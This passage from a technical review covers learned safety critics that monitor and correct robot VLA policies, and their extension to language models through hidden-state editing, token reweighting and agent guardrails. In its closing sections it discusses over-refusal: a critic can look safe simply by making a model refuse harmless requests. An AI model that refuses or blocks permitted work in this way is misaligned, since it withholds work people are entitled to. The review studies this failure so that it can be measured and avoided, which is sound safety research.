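Later critics learn from runs of the policy they will guide, including its failures. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) run a VLA called π0.5 on each task, then label each run a success or a failure. Their critic, HDH, predicts the probability that the run will succeed if the robot executes a given sequence of eight actions and then returns to the base policy. This is policy evaluation, as in TAIL-Safe. HDH has only 845,000 parameters because it uses image features that the VLA has already computed. Its input also includes the last three decisions, which help it distinguish a finished subtask from a failed attempt.

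HDH chooses between two samples at a time, but a run on a real robot can contain up to 75 such choices. In 150 real runs per method across three tasks, successes rose from 67 to 101. In simulation the gain was smaller, from 78.8% to 82.3% over 600 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in eight. The critic raised the median time per decision in simulation only from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Hsieh and colleagues also had GPT-5 and GPT-6 choose between the two samples. The models took 27.7 and 7.4 seconds per decision, respectively, and did no better than HDH.

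Sampling takes much longer than scoring. *DiVeR* (2026), another method that ranks a VLA's samples, scores each one in less than half a millisecond, but π0.5 takes about 205 milliseconds to generate 16.

A critic can also change the action while the VLA is generating it, using the guidance described earlier for diffusion and flow policies. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six real tasks with 40 runs each, and successes rose from 144 to 198 out of 240. It also included a control that TAIL-Safe's tests lack, replacing the critic's gradient with a random vector of the same length. On three of the tasks, the critic's gradient raised success by 25 percentage points, while the random vector lowered it by 13.

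This supports the critic's direction, but the corrections were puzzlingly small. They typically moved the action by only 3% to 5% of the distance between two ordinary samples from the policy. A random change of about that size seems unlikely to cause a 13-point drop, so differences between test sessions may have affected the figures.

### Knowing the danger without knowing the remedy

All of these tests count finished tasks, but a robot can do damage while finishing a task. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) found that π0.5 succeeded in 88.0% of runs on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of simulated tasks, but only 70.5% of runs were free of safety violations. A violation meant pushing another object by more than 5 millimetres, pressing with more than 200 newtons, hitting the arm against itself or tilting a carried object too far.

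Bolla first measured how much a perfect prediction would help, by using the simulator itself as the world model:

1. Copy the simulator's exact state and simulate the VLA's first sample, a sequence of ten actions.
2. If it causes no violation, execute the first five actions and then start again.
3. Otherwise simulate 15 more samples and choose the one with the fewest violations.
4. If every sample causes a violation, also simulate lifting the arm straight up and lifting it away from the nearest object, and use one of these if it causes fewer.

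Over 200 matched pairs of runs, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 70.5% to 94.0% but lowered task success from 88.0% to 83.0%. It made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe. It was far too slow for a real robot, which needs a new decision every quarter of a second. When the first sample was unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 seconds on average.

Learned critics would be fast enough, but the ones Bolla trained barely distinguished between a VLA's samples. Across all states, critics that received the action had an AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864, but a critic given only the state also reached 0.864. When Bolla compared only samples from the same state, the critics' AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.560, where chance is 0.5.

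A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 14 of 16 samples are unsafe in one state and 2 of 16 are unsafe in another. A critic gives every sample in the first state a score of −1 and every sample in the second a score of 1. A randomly chosen safe sample then scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one 77% of the time and ties with it 22% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.875, even though the critic cannot rank samples from the same state.

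The training data may explain much of the problem. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe samples, and a critic can learn to rank samples only from those. Bolla found that ranking improved slightly with more such decisions, but not with more weight on the existing ones. The results cover only critics trained on one policy's data, so they do not rule out better critics. HDH's real-robot gains suggest that ranking for task success can work, though Hsieh and colleagues did not measure how well their critic ranks samples within a state.

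For this VLA, having a good backup action mattered more than choosing among samples. In 44% of the LIBERO-10 decisions where the first sample was unsafe, all 64 samples were unsafe, so even perfect ranking could not have found a safe one. A simpler filter that tried only the two lifting motions, without ranking samples, came within 3.5 points of the full filter's safety gain, but it lowered task success by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter.

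The simulator also needs precise object positions. On LIBERO-Spatial, a related set of tasks, a median position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain. A filter that reads positions from a camera would have to be more accurate than that, including for objects the robot is holding.

### Safety rules in plain language

A VLA can take on a new task from a written instruction, but most critics learn one fixed definition of failure. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a critic that also takes a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". It uses features from π0.5's vision and language layers and predicts the least safe point ahead with the discounted reachability equation. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) gives some support for using those layers. It tested VLAs on videos of dangerous situations and found that several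 responded to danger more strongly in their vision and language layers than in the layers that generate actions. Their first actions still mostly moved towards the danger.

The written rule affected the robot's behaviour. In a simulated grasping task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched an unmentioned object in 74% of the runs where it steered towards that object. With objects the critic had not seen in training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the critic barely distinguished forbidden objects from unmentioned ones.

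Improving safety also greatly reduced task success. The table compares this critic with Bolla's filter and with *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), which shields a VLA using an estimate of the hazard's position.

| System | Unsafe runs, without → with (%) | Task success, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator, Bolla | 29.5 → 6.0 | 88.0 → 83.0 |
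| Written-rule critic, Tabbara and colleagues | 76 → 46 | 100 → 40 |
| Hazard-position shield, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 |

The rows cover different tasks, so they are not a ranking. Tabbara and colleagues tested the written-rule critic in only 50 scenes, on a hand-designed controller instead of a VLA. Poor vision does not explain all of the critic's errors. When they gave a version of it the true object positions, success rose to 60%, but the robot still collided in 46% of runs.

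The trade-off between obeying the rule and completing the task disappears when the rule is part of the task. In a block-stacking test, the controller always reached for the wrong block without the critic, and the rule specified the right one. Adding the critic raised the share of correctly built stacks from 0% to 52%.

Training a fully general critic would also require a person or an automated system to label failures for any rule a user might write. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as labellers on 500 images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe images. A critic trained on such labels would learn to accept the failures they missed, so the team computed the training labels from known distances instead.

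Developers can also use a safety critic to retrain the VLA. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), the VLA learns from task rewards where the critic scores its actions as safe, and from the critic's gradient elsewhere. This adds no delay at decision time, but it changes the base policy.

### Text as states and actions

A language model in its basic form is also an imitation policy, because it learns from human-written text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The rest of the method applies to language models as follows.

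| Robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Human-written text |
| State | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Next state | The same text with the token added |
| Rollout | A complete answer |
| Label for a run | A rating of the complete answer |

Predicting the next state is easier for a language model than for a robot because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. A critic that scores a single answer therefore needs no world model.

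The labels are less precise because a rating usually covers a whole answer. A critic trained on such ratings learns the average rating of the answers that continue from a given text. If harmful answers are rated −1 and others 1, and 3 in 10 continuations are harmful, the text so far should score 0.4. As with TAIL-Safe's outcome labels, a low score would not mean the harm is unavoidable.

Correcting the action is harder because tokens are discrete. A critic cannot move a language model's output slightly from "mix" towards "never" the way it can make a robot brake slightly more. It can instead change the token probabilities, either directly or by changing the numbers from which the model computes them.

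### Editing the hidden state

RE-Control, a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues, applies the critic's gradient to the hidden state, the vector that the model computes from the text so far. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) gives its central equation,

next token ~ softmax(W(z + u) + b),

where z is the hidden state just before the output layer, u is the correction, and W and b are the output layer's weights. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The method has five steps:

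1. Generate answers to a large set of prompts, and store the hidden state at each token and a reward for each complete answer. Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts.
2. Train a small network V to predict the reward from the hidden state.
3. While the model writes a new answer, compute z and start with u = 0.
4. Change u by gradient ascent to increase V.
5. Sample a token from the corrected probabilities, add it to the text, and return to step 3.

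The critic is much smaller than the language model. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) builds on RE-Control and uses the same three-layer design, which has about 34 million parameters for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. *Pref-CTRL* also adds a loss that separates preferred from rejected answers.

Unlike in a robot's correction, V scores an edited description of the text so far, not the text that will result from the chosen token. This is like changing a robot's sensor readings until the critic rates them safe, then executing the base policy's response to those readings. Scoring the text again after adding the token would show whether the correction worked.

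The equation also shows how an edit can damage fluency. The edit adds w·u to each token's score, where w is that token's row of W, which multiplies the token's probability by e^(w·u) before rescaling. Because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and u has only a few thousand components, the edit cannot adjust each token separately, so a correction meant to suppress one word also changes the probabilities of others.

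| Next token | Probability before | w·u | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mix" | 0.800 | −2 | 0.24 |
| "Never" | 0.199 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A meaningless fragment | 0.001 | +5 | 0.33 |

The edit makes the dangerous word much less likely, but a third of the answers now start with nonsense. Limiting the length of u makes nonsense less likely but also weakens the correction. The critic's score may not reflect the damage, because the critic was trained on hidden states from real text, and an edited state may not correspond to any text.

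### Reweighting candidate tokens

A critic can avoid most of this problem by scoring only tokens that the model already considers likely:

1. Take the 20 most probable next tokens.
2. Add each to the text so far and let the critic score the result.
3. Multiply each token's probability by e^(score/β) and rescale the results to add up to one.
4. Sample a token, add it to the text and repeat.

The temperature β sets how strongly the critic affects the choice. Nakamoto and colleagues give the same kind of rule for robot actions, as an alternative to always taking the highest score. With β = 0.5 and three candidates, the cleaning-product example becomes:

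| Next token | Probability before | Critic's score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mix" | 0.60 | −0.8 | 0.06 |
| "Never" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| "First" | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

A meaningless fragment would not be among the candidates, so the critic could not promote it. But the critic also cannot add a safe continuation to which the model assigns low probability, just as ranking a VLA's samples fails when all of them are unsafe.

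Reweighting can also take a lot of computation. If the critic reads hidden states, the language model has to process all 20 extended texts before choosing each token, which comes to 10,000 texts for a 500-token answer. An action-conditioned critic, which takes the current hidden state and a candidate token as input, would avoid this. But its scores would have to distinguish between candidates at the same point in the text, and Bolla's results show that good overall accuracy does not guarantee that.

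A single token is often a poor guide to how an answer will continue. For example, "First" could begin a warning or a recipe. Scoring whole sentences gives the critic more information, much as HDH scores eight robot actions together, but the model then has to generate several sentences for each one it keeps.

### Agents that can recover

The robot method suits language models best when they act as agents, because their actions then have consequences outside the text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build guardrails for such agents from safety-critical control theory. Most existing guardrails block outputs they classify as harmful, and the agent then refuses to act. Refusing can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent is driving a car.

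Pandya and colleagues' guardrail monitors the agent's proposed actions, predicts whether they will lead to failure, and replaces risky ones with safe ones. It learns by reinforcement learning in the model's internal representation of the situation, and the same guardrail can work with different models. They report that it kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy in simulated driving and online shopping while preserving task performance.

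Bankruptcy makes a good failure set because an account balance is easy to check. It also has doomed states. Suppose an agent runs a shop with $500 in the bank, an $800 bill due in three days, and sales of at most $50 a day. The shop is not yet bankrupt, but it will be if it cannot borrow or delay the bill. A filter that checked only the current balance would have approved the order that led to the bill.

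### Harm without a failure set

Ordinary conversation has no visible sign of harm comparable to an account balance or a spilt bag of sweets. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis. If the conversation doesn't show who is reading, a critic must give both cases the same score, which will be wrong for one of them. More training data of the same kind cannot fix this, because the text lacks the information needed to distinguish the two cases. Harm can also be spread over several conversations that each look innocent.

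Rules designed for physical accidents can give wrong results for text. A robot cannot undo a crash later in the run, so its safety value is determined by the worst point ahead. But a language model's answer may quote a dangerous claim to refute it, and a critic that scored the answer by its worst sentence would block the refutation. Scoring only the complete answer avoids this mistake, but it is too late if the user reads each word as it appears.

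A chat model can almost always stop or decline, a backup action that most robots lack. This makes it easy to build a critic that looks safe, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. The equivalent of testing a robot for stalls is to count both how many harmful answers the critic prevents and how often it makes the model refuse harmless questions or answer them poorly.

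General preference scores cannot replace these counts. Pref-CTRL and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) both edit a model's hidden states, without changing its weights, to produce answers that people prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is safer, clearer or more polite, so a higher preference score does not show that a model has become less harmful.
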